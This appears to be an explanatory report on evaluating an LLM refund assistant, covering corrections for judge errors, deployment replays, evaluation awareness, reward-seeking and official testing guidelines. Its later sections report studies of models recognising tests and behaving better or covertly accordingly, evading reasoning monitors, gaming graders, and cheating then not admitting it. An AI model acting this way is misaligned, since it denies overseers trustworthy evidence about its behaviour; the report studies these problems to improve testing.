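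Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. Their formulas also show how many labels each method needs. For the example judge, a true score of 66.7%, randomly chosen labels and unlimited judge verdicts, a margin of ±5 points requires roughly:

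| Method | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Human grading alone | 340 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 555 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 255 |
| PPI++ | 210 |

With this judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction needs more human labels than grading without a judge.

### Does the judge save any human work?

Recent judges often have the same problem. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, in 56 pairings. With a Rogan-Gladen-type correction, using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairings. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it did so in none. The calculation also leaves out the work of finding enough incorrect answers to label, so real savings would be smaller.

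Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges produced savings on Chatbot Arena votes, although the strongest came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to produce them.

PPI++ should do better, but it can't get much information from a weak judge. Chen and colleagues tried the methods on three sets of Chatbot Arena votes that compared Claude Opus 4 with another model. They used human votes on 10% of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 labels, and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction. The human votes alone would have given an interval of about 24 to 26 points by the ordinary formula, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful.

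*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a similar result for workers' ratings of AI responses. Adding judge predictions to a small set of human ratings didn't consistently make the estimates more precise, and the intervals were wider.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb based on the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's. The judge is worth using above about 0.4, and at 0.4 it makes each human label as useful as about one and a half labels without the judge. Below 0.2, it is too poor to use. The example judge's squared correlation is 0.38. Arawjo also sets a minimum of 15 human labels, because with very few labels these methods can perform worse than human grading alone.

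### When the labelled messages come from an older version

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the labelled messages as on the rest. This is a safe assumption if the labelled messages are chosen at random from the messages being scored. It may not hold if they come from an earlier version of the assistant, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

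Suppose half of the old version's messages were good and the example judge rated 60% of them good. Prediction-powered inference then subtracts ten points from the judge's figure. In the new version, 80% of the messages are good and the judge rates 78% of them good. Subtracting ten points gives 68%, which is 12 points too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 80%, which is correct.

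Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the test set's true score at 50% and varied the labelled set's true score from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed unbiased, which is their main reason for preferring it despite its larger variance.

That advantage disappears if the judge's sensitivity or specificity changes too. For example, the new version may write longer messages, and the judge may score longer messages higher. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long outputs. A simpler solution is to label a fresh random sample from every new version and use PPI++. This takes more human work, but the airline doesn't have to assume that the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions.

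### Low Youden's J and shared error rates

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen correction, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad outputs equally often. Dividing by a J below 1 magnifies any error in the raw score. A three-point error becomes five points when J is 0.6 and 30 points when J is 0.1.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that comparisons between models are especially fragile. An evaluator can halve the labelling by measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for a second model, but this works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for both.

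Fiedler tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 was right 71.8%. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

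| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen 2.5's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

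Both judges ranked the weaker model first. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for Gemma 3.

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can't fix their order. When one corrected score is subtracted from the other, the specificity in the numerators cancels out, so the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. For Mistral Large, the corrected gap is −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33. The correction therefore kept the wrong order and made the gap look much larger.

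Using separate error rates removed that bias, but J was so low for Gemma 3 that the intervals became useless. PPI++ got the order right but overstated the lead almost threefold. With such weak judges, PPI++ relies mostly on the human-labelled third of the questions, and Gemma 3 probably did unusually well on those by chance.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may have been reasonable. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a judge that rejected the answer for that reason would be counted as wrong. This may have lowered J, but it doesn't make the shared correction safer, because an evaluator would have seen the same misleading figures.

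The shared correction can mislead even when the error rates look similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal, with a true gap of 0.3 points, and J didn't differ clearly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave gaps of less than one point. If the airline is choosing between two models for its assistant, it should therefore have people label messages from both.

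### What to report with a judge's score

Fiedler's checklist for reporting judge-based results would require the airline to publish:

- whether the score is raw or corrected and, if corrected, by which method
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with confidence intervals
- the size of the human-labelled set, and whether its labels come from one model or from each model compared
- a confidence interval for the score, with the sources of uncertainty it covers
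- in a comparison, the difference in J between the models, also with an interval

It should also report how it chose the labelled messages, because prediction-powered inference depends on random selection. If J is low or differs between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the method with the most favourable result.

Raw agreement can't replace these figures. In Choi and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but accepting every answer would have been right for 80.5% of them. Correcting Claude Sonnet 5's score would have taken four times as many human labels as grading GPT-5.5 directly.

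Statistical tests on raw judge scores can be misleading even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when several common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". For example, a judge with high agreement might still slightly favour longer messages. With enough messages, that preference can produce a statistically significant lead for the system that writes more.

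### Are the human labels right?

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If the airline's graders make mistakes, the formula for a judge's expected score applies to them too. For example, if they accept 95% of good messages and 20% of bad ones, an assistant that is right half the time will score 57.5% in human grading, and a perfectly corrected judge will give it the same score.

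Choi and colleagues show how to correct for the graders' errors as well, but their method requires messages whose true quality is already known, for example because experts have settled every disagreement. It also requires that the judge and the graders don't tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Different groups of people can also measure different things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with those of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, because each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers'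 no better than the judge's did.

The experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written the summary, whereas the crowdworkers' depended on the source article and hardly at all on the system. An evaluator comparing the systems would therefore have learned almost nothing from the crowdworkers, however consistent they were. The study doesn't prove that the experts were right. The two groups also worked differently, since the experts saw one another's scores before a second round of rating. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers have never agreed on how to collect human judgements of generated text, so agreement with those judgements is weak evidence that a judge measures quality.

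The airline has an easier task than researchers who ask whether a summary is coherent, because its policy settles most questions about a refund. Two people can grade each message with the policy in front of them, and a refund specialist can decide when they disagree. This will catch many individual mistakes, but not a misreading of the policy that both graders share.

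## Do test results carry over to real use?

Suppose the airline has corrected for its judge's errors and knows that the assistant handles 90% of the test cases well. This figure predicts next month's service only if customers' requests resemble the test cases, the system stays the same, and the model behaves the same way with customers as it does in tests. The figure is also a less reliable predictor if someone has trained the model to raise it.

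### Real users are unlike test items

In a recent medical study, chatbots that did well on their own were little help to the people using them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people to identify the condition in a medical scenario, drawn from a set of ten, and decide what to do about it. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

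Tested on their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, both no better than the control group.

Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three causes: people often didn't know what to tell the chatbot, small differences in their questions led to very different answers, and they struggled to separate good advice from bad. A test item usually contains every fact the model needs, but an airline customer may not mention a flight she has already taken because she doesn't realise it affects her refund.

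Bean and colleagues also found that neither multiple-choice benchmarks nor simulated users predicted these failures. Benchmarks such as τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer, may therefore miss similar problems. However, the three chatbots in the study are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out scenarios, so even this study only approximates real use.

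Before releasing the assistant, the airline can ask people who don't know the policy to request refunds in their own words. A hundred such chats would show whether customers often leave out important facts, but would probably miss rare failures.

### Replaying real conversations

If a system is already in use, its past conversations can serve as test items for the next version. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI:

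1. They took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. A judge model counted the replies that showed each known kind of misbehaviour, which gave a forecast of how common it would be.
4. After release, the same judge graded live conversations, so that the researchers could check the forecast.

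The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. The researchers compared the replays with OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as often as guessing would.

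Predicting the rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays gave a better forecast in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming no change would have. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from technical differences between the replay system and the live one, which OpenAI may be able to fix. But a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million, however realistic the replay is.

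The airline could replay last month's chats with a test refund tool that pays nothing. It would have to restore each booking to how it stood when the customer wrote, or the assistant might find that the customer had already received the refund. The replay can also test only one reply at a time, because nobody knows what the customer would have written after a different answer.

People without access to a company's logs can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

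### When the system or its users change

The airline can rerun its regression tests after each of its own changes, but it may not know when its provider changes something. So it should also run the tests on a schedule, and keep using the same model version if the provider allows it.

Even when the model version stays fixed, what customers ask can change. After a storm, for example, the assistant may get thousands of questions about cancelled flights, a topic that was rare in its tests. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI also edited the models' instructions during those periods, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of the variation.

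To find such changes, the airline has to sample live chats. Suppose 2% of the assistant's replies are wrong, and staff check 200 random chats a week. If the airline investigates whenever staff find nine or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If the error rate then doubles to 4%, the airline has a 41% chance of catching the change in any one week, and will take about two and a half weeks on average to catch it. At 10,000 chats a day, the assistant will make about 3,400 extra errors in that time. A larger sample would shorten the delay but take more staff time.

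Complaints are easy to collect, but Pan and colleagues point out that incident counts aren't rates unless someone records how much the system was used. A rise to twelve complaints a week could mean worse service or just more customers.

Complaints also miss errors that customers don't notice or don't mind. Someone who receives $320 instead of $270 is unlikely to write in, and someone who is wrongly told that a ticket is non-refundable may believe it. Automatic statistics, such as the average refund or the share of chats passed to staff, can show that something has changed, but not whether the assistant is wrong. For example, the average refund also falls when more customers buy basic tickets.

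Live chats don't come with correct answers to check against. A program can recalculate every refund that the policy clearly determines. For part-used tickets, where the right amount is uncertain, the airline can rerun a reworded copy of the message on a test system and see whether the amount changes. Neither check will detect a policy that someone entered wrongly in both the assistant and the checking program, so a person also has to compare a sample of chats with the original policy.

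### Can models tell that they are being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete record and asked whether it came from a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for "metagaming", which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded.

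| Source of the records | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first measure shows only that the model can recognise a test when asked. The other two come closer to showing whether it was thinking about a test while it worked, but they miss anything the model doesn't write down. GPT-5.2 often recognised tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

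Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested, according to Anthropic's system card, as reported by Nolan (2025) in *‘I think you’re testing me’*. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found signs of this evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from the more recent GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Measures based on written reasoning may therefore miss more of its evaluation awareness. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests.

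Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. His worry is reasonable, but the scores alone can't show whether he is right, because GPT-6.2 Astra might have earned the same scores without recognising any of the tests.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, hide what it can do (known as sandbagging), or behave as usual. To find out which, researchers change what the model believes about the test and see whether its behaviour changes.

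One way to check whether a model behaves differently when tested is to tell it that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that called the task part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

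The added line may also have worked as a hint, because it told the model that its behaviour mattered. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) separated the effect of such a hint from the effect of knowing about the test. Its agents worked on long tasks and came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling the agents only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's real purpose changed their success rate substantially, and a false purpose changed it substantially in the opposite direction.

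The same study compared how six models behaved in these tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. For example, an agent might ignore a warning because it thinks the test measures whether it can finish the job.

If telling a model that it is being tested makes no difference to its behaviour, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may already have recognised the test. Researchers can instead remove the model's awareness of the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, describes an experiment that removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning. The model then acted covertly more often, so recognising the test had made its earlier result look better.

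Evaluation awareness can bias a safety score in either direction, so a tester can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. Making tests more realistic helps more. In the table above, GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones. Agents are harder to test this way because the replay has to imitate every tool the agent uses. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses for coding agents. When a second model was shown a real and a simulated record and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original records, the code as it stood at the time and similar sources.

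Replays can't cover dangerous situations that have never come up in real use. Testers have to invent those, and the model may detect from the invented details that it is being tested. For ordinary refunds, the airline can mostly avoid this problem by using real messages and realistic bookings, without placeholder names such as "Test User".

### Training a model to please its grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of unit tests, a judge or some other program. Suppose a developer trains the refund assistant with a judge that gives higher scores to answers containing the phrase "under our policy". The judge's scores will rise whether the assistant learns to explain the policy better or just learns to use the phrase.

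This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, applies the law to both benchmark scores and training rewards. Testing the assistant on new cases doesn't solve the problem if the same judge grades them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, which is how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, an ordinary test can't detect reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same way.

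The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader and the developer favoured different behaviour. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Stating the preferences in the prompt might not have worked, because the model could have treated the statements as false or recognised a test.

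Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in points |
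|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Other tests by Højmark and colleagues suggest that the late version had not simply absorbed the documents better. In 14 coding tests, the conflict was over style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership.

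The study shows that this kind of training can make a model more reward-seeking, but it doesn't show how reward-seeking any released model is. The versions tested had no safety training, and the tests covered only coding tasks. The strength of the trend also varied between tests.

A tester can reduce the problem by using a grader that played no part in training. If the assistant learned to get high scores from one grader by using a stock phrase, a second grader may not reward the phrase, and a check of the payment records won't. This helps less if the two graders share a bias, or if the assistant has learned to predict what any grader is likely to reward.

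Asking a model whether it cheated is little help. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't depend on a model's honesty, but it requires retraining the model, which an airline renting one from a provider often can't do.

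## How do testing guidelines combine these methods before release?

Three official documents from 2026 give voluntary guidance on planning a whole evaluation. The Starter Kit from Singapore's IMDA, published in January, covers finished applications. It draws on a public consultation and on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which more than 30 companies tested real applications.

The second document, AI 800-2, is a draft on automated benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency, announced it on 30 January in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The third is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, released in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Singapore.

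| | Starter Kit | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Network document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Applications and their components | Models and agents | Models |
| Main readers | Developers, testers and compliance staff | Technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators | Outside evaluators |
| Methods | Benchmarks, perturbation tests and red-teaming | Automated benchmarks | Existing automated benchmarks |
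| Last step | Decide whether the application meets its thresholds | Report the results | Debug the evaluation |

NIST took comments until 31 March. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December, and the Network's document still cites the draft. NIST has since issued other drafts. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals, which is closer to what the airline needs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), announced on 24 November, concerns uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves people's ability to carry out a task. ("SI" is presumably short for super intelligence, now a topic heading on NIST's website.)

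### Testing a model with existing benchmarks

The Network's document is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks on models. It advises them to first state why they are testing and define the ability they want to measure, then look for a benchmark that measures it. Before using a benchmark, they should read some of its items, check that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the models may have been trained on it.

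Grading should be the same for every model, but the prompts can differ. If the airline gives two models the same prompt, it learns which does better with that prompt. To learn which model is capable of better results, it can tune a prompt for each, a practice evaluators call capability elicitation.

The Network also warns that automation can shift a test towards whatever a machine can easily score. The airline might check refund amounts thoroughly but fail to check whether customers understand the explanations. When a model does the grading, evaluators should compare its grades with human grades on a representative sample.

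The document does not cover red-teaming, agents, tests that evaluators build themselves or how to interpret results. The refund assistant is an agent and the airline would write its own test cases, so the airline can use this advice on design and grading but needs other sources for the rest of its plan. For agents, the Network refers readers to work including the NIST draft and the study by Rabanser and colleagues.

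### From risks to thresholds

The Starter Kit has three steps: choose the relevant risks and set a threshold for each, run the tests, and analyse the results. It covers five risks, all of which could affect the refund assistant:

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The assistant calls the $50 fee an airport tax |
| Bias in decision making | The refund depends on the customer's name |
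| Undesirable content | The assistant insults a customer |
| Data leakage | One customer sees another's booking |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | The assistant accepts a forged policy |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Sets of this size are large enough to find common faults but not rare ones.

IMDA recommends rule-based grading for anything a program can verify, and a language-model judge when grading requires interpretation. A judge trained for one kind of grading may be more consistent, but it needs suitable training data and may not work well on other tasks. In every case, human experts should check a sample of the grades.

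Component tests help testers find the cause of a failure. If the assistant states the wrong fee, its search step may have missed the right rule, or the model may have misread it. IMDA suggests first checking the search step's recall, the share of relevant passages it finds, because models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant ones. KnowOrNot, a tool from Singapore's government technology agency, removes pieces of information one at a time and tests whether the model still answers. The airline could remove the rule on part-used tickets and check that the assistant passes those requests to staff instead of inventing an amount.

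Even a careful test can miss errors that its chosen measure doesn't capture. In one pilot project, the testing company Resaro tested an application that summarises money-laundering alerts, using 200 samples in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with realistic errors, such as missing values. To detect invented content, Resaro measured precision, the share of stated facts that were correct. A summary that left out the most suspicious payment could still score 100%.

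IMDA wants organisations to set thresholds before testing, so that they can't change them to suit the results. For severe or irreversible harm, it recommends "hard gates", where even rare failures are unacceptable. For other failures, organisations can compare the application with human performance, similar products, the underlying model or its own previous version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses, but a single failure on a high-stakes question still requires investigation.

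An organisation may adjust a threshold after testing if it documents the evidence. This is reasonable when the failures turn out to be harmless, but a team under deadline pressure could also loosen a threshold just to pass. The airline could require new test cases whenever it loosens one.

The Starter Kit makes an important error when it states that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, a figure from Safeer Mohiuddin's contribution to the pilot's main report. Running 10,000 prompts gives only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. The correct figure strengthens the conclusion that testers can't find rare failures just by running more prompts.

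### Criticism of the NIST draft

The three parts of NIST's draft cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. NIST has observed elsewhere that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", and the draft addresses this weakness.

The Princeton University researchers who conducted the reliability study support this structure in their comment to NIST, but argue that the draft concentrates too much on capability. They ask NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right and to recommend perturbation tests and measures of the system's confidence. They also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, and to make clear in any claim about the results whether a person will review the system's output. The draft already mentions robustness and worst-case behaviour, so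 much of this would extend its existing advice.

Eighteen civil-rights and civil-society groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), also commented. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on a test of whether language models steered homebuyers by race. The main grading was automatic, but people who checked the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic grading had missed. NFHA also found that a provider could break the test by withdrawing the judge model.

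The groups want discrimination tests and stricter standards for uses such as housing, lending and employment. They also ask for human review, red-teaming and field tests alongside benchmarks, and for advice on what to do when a test reveals harm. Some of these requests fall outside the scope of a document about automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. But a company that followed only the current draft could miss the failures the groups describe.

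NIST doesn't appear to have replied to either comment, and it said in January that it did not plan to publish the feedback.

### A test plan for the refund assistant

Suppose the airline handles 10,000 refund chats a day, and its human agents get 2% of refunds wrong. A wrong refund costs the airline $60 on average, including the time staff spend correcting it. The airline could combine the guidance with the methods in earlier sections as follows:

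| When | Test | Size | Who grades | What stops the change or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | Core refund cases | 40 cases, 10 runs each | A program | Any case fails at least 3 of its 10 runs |
| Every change | Limits built into the tools | 20 direct calls | A program | Any failure |
| Before release | Random past requests | 1,000, one run each | A program, with a specialist for unclear cases | More than 12 wrong refunds |
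| Before release | The same requests rerun, reworded and with different names | 3,000 runs | A program, with the specialist's answers | Errors clearly more common in one version |
| Before release | Explanations from the 1,000 requests | All 1,000 | A judge, with people grading 200 | Lower end of the 95% interval below 90% |
| Before release | Red-teaming | Five people for two days | People | Any attack that obtains money or another customer's data |
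| In use | Core refund cases | Every night | A program | Same rule as for a change; a failure starts an investigation |
| In use | Random live chats | 200 a week | Staff | Nine or more errors start an investigation |

**Core cases.** The 40 cases should include the $320 flexible ticket, basic tickets that get nothing, cancellations on either side of the 24-hour limit and anything that has gone wrong before. If the assistant handles each case correctly 99% of the time, this rule will wrongly stop about one change in 200. It has a 95% chance of catching a case whose success rate has fallen to 50%, but only a 62% chance if the rate has fallen to 70%. The airline can accept these error rates because a false alarm takes an engineer perhaps an hour to deal with, and the release tests may still catch a missed fault.

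**Wrong refunds.** Human agents have a 2% error rate, and their mistakes cost the airline $12,000 a day. The assistant's mistakes would cost the same at that rate. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 2%, the assistant can get at most 12 of 1,000 random requests wrong. A version with a true error rate of 1% would fail this test about one time in five, but a larger sample would make that less likely.

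If 5% of requests concern part-used tickets, the sample will contain about 50 of them. Even if all of them were refunded correctly, there would be too much doubt, so the airline could send these requests to staff until it has tested more of them.

**Rewording and names.** If changing the name has no effect, requests that go wrong under only one of the two names should divide about evenly between them. With 12 such requests, a split of 10 to 2 or worse would occur by chance 4% of the time. Unequal treatment could be illegal, even though each error may cost only $60, so the airline's lawyers should review a split like that before release. The same comparison works for rewording, with the plain reruns as a baseline. All 4,000 runs would cost about $120 at 3 cents per run, the cost in Bhardwaj's experiments.

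A poor explanation costs less than a wrong refund. If one in five poor explanations leads to a phone call that costs $8, a 10% rate of poor explanations would cost $1,600 a day, so a 90% threshold is easier to justify for explanations. If people rate 95% of their 200 explanations as good, the lower end of the interval is about 92% from those grades alone. An accurate judge can narrow the interval, and staff can read the explanations it rejects. The airline should keep the human-graded messages so that it can check a replacement if the provider withdraws the judge.

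**Hard gates.** Suppose showing one customer another's booking costs $5,000. To keep the expected loss below $500 a day, the error would have to occur in fewer than one in 100,000 chats, and showing that would take about 300,000 test chats without a single error. As with group refunds, the airline should instead build the limit into the tool, so that a lookup returns only the verified customer's bookings. Such limits don't vary from run to run, so a single failure is enough to stop a change.

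**Red-teaming** comes after the other release tests, because skilled attackers shouldn't spend their time on faults that a program can find. The airline should repeat it when the model or tools change. Public collections of attacks are a useful start, but the airline also needs its own. In the Singapore pilot, testers of CheckMate, a fact-checking service on WhatsApp, added 386 handwritten prompts to public collections and concluded that attacks specific to the service were essential.

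A successful attack should block the release even if it took fifty attempts to find, because customers can share it. If 100 people a day used it to get $320 each on basic tickets, the airline would lose $32,000 a day. Every successful attack should also become a permanent test case. If no attack succeeds, the assistant still has to pass the other tests.

### How good is good enough?

IMDA leaves the threshold to each organisation. The Network's document doesn't cover how to interpret results, and NIST's draft ends with how to report them. The airline's 2% limit is therefore its own choice, and other reasonable-sounding methods give very different answers.

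If the airline used Litmus's default of 95%, it would accept 500 wrong refunds a day, at a cost of $30,000. That default is meant for prompts designed to provoke bad responses, so it makes little sense for ordinary requests. If the airline counted only its own costs, it might accept even more errors. If a chat with a human agent costs $8, plus an average of $1.20 for mistakes, and the assistant costs almost nothing to run, the assistant would save money at any error rate below about 15%. But this calculation leaves out the losses of customers who never get the money they are owed.

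Even the comparison with human agents is disputable, because different agents make different mistakes, while the assistant may make the same mistake with every customer in the same situation. An assistant with an overall error rate of 2% could still fail one small group of customers nearly every time.

Results from different kinds of tests are also hard to combine. Mohiuddin suggests a pass rate for fixed test cases, critical failures per 5,000 runs for simulations, an average quality score for human review, and the time to a successful attack for red-teaming. There is no obvious way to decide whether fewer wrong refunds make up for a system that attackers can fool in half the time. The airline's plan avoids this problem by making each test a separate condition for release, but the airline could then reject a version that is better overall than the one in use.

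IMDA hopes that testing will become standardised enough to compare applications. For now, two companies can both report that their assistants meet "baseline safety and reliability" even if one allows a wrong-refund rate of 2% and the other 10%. Customers and regulators can't tell the difference unless the companies publish their thresholds and test cases.
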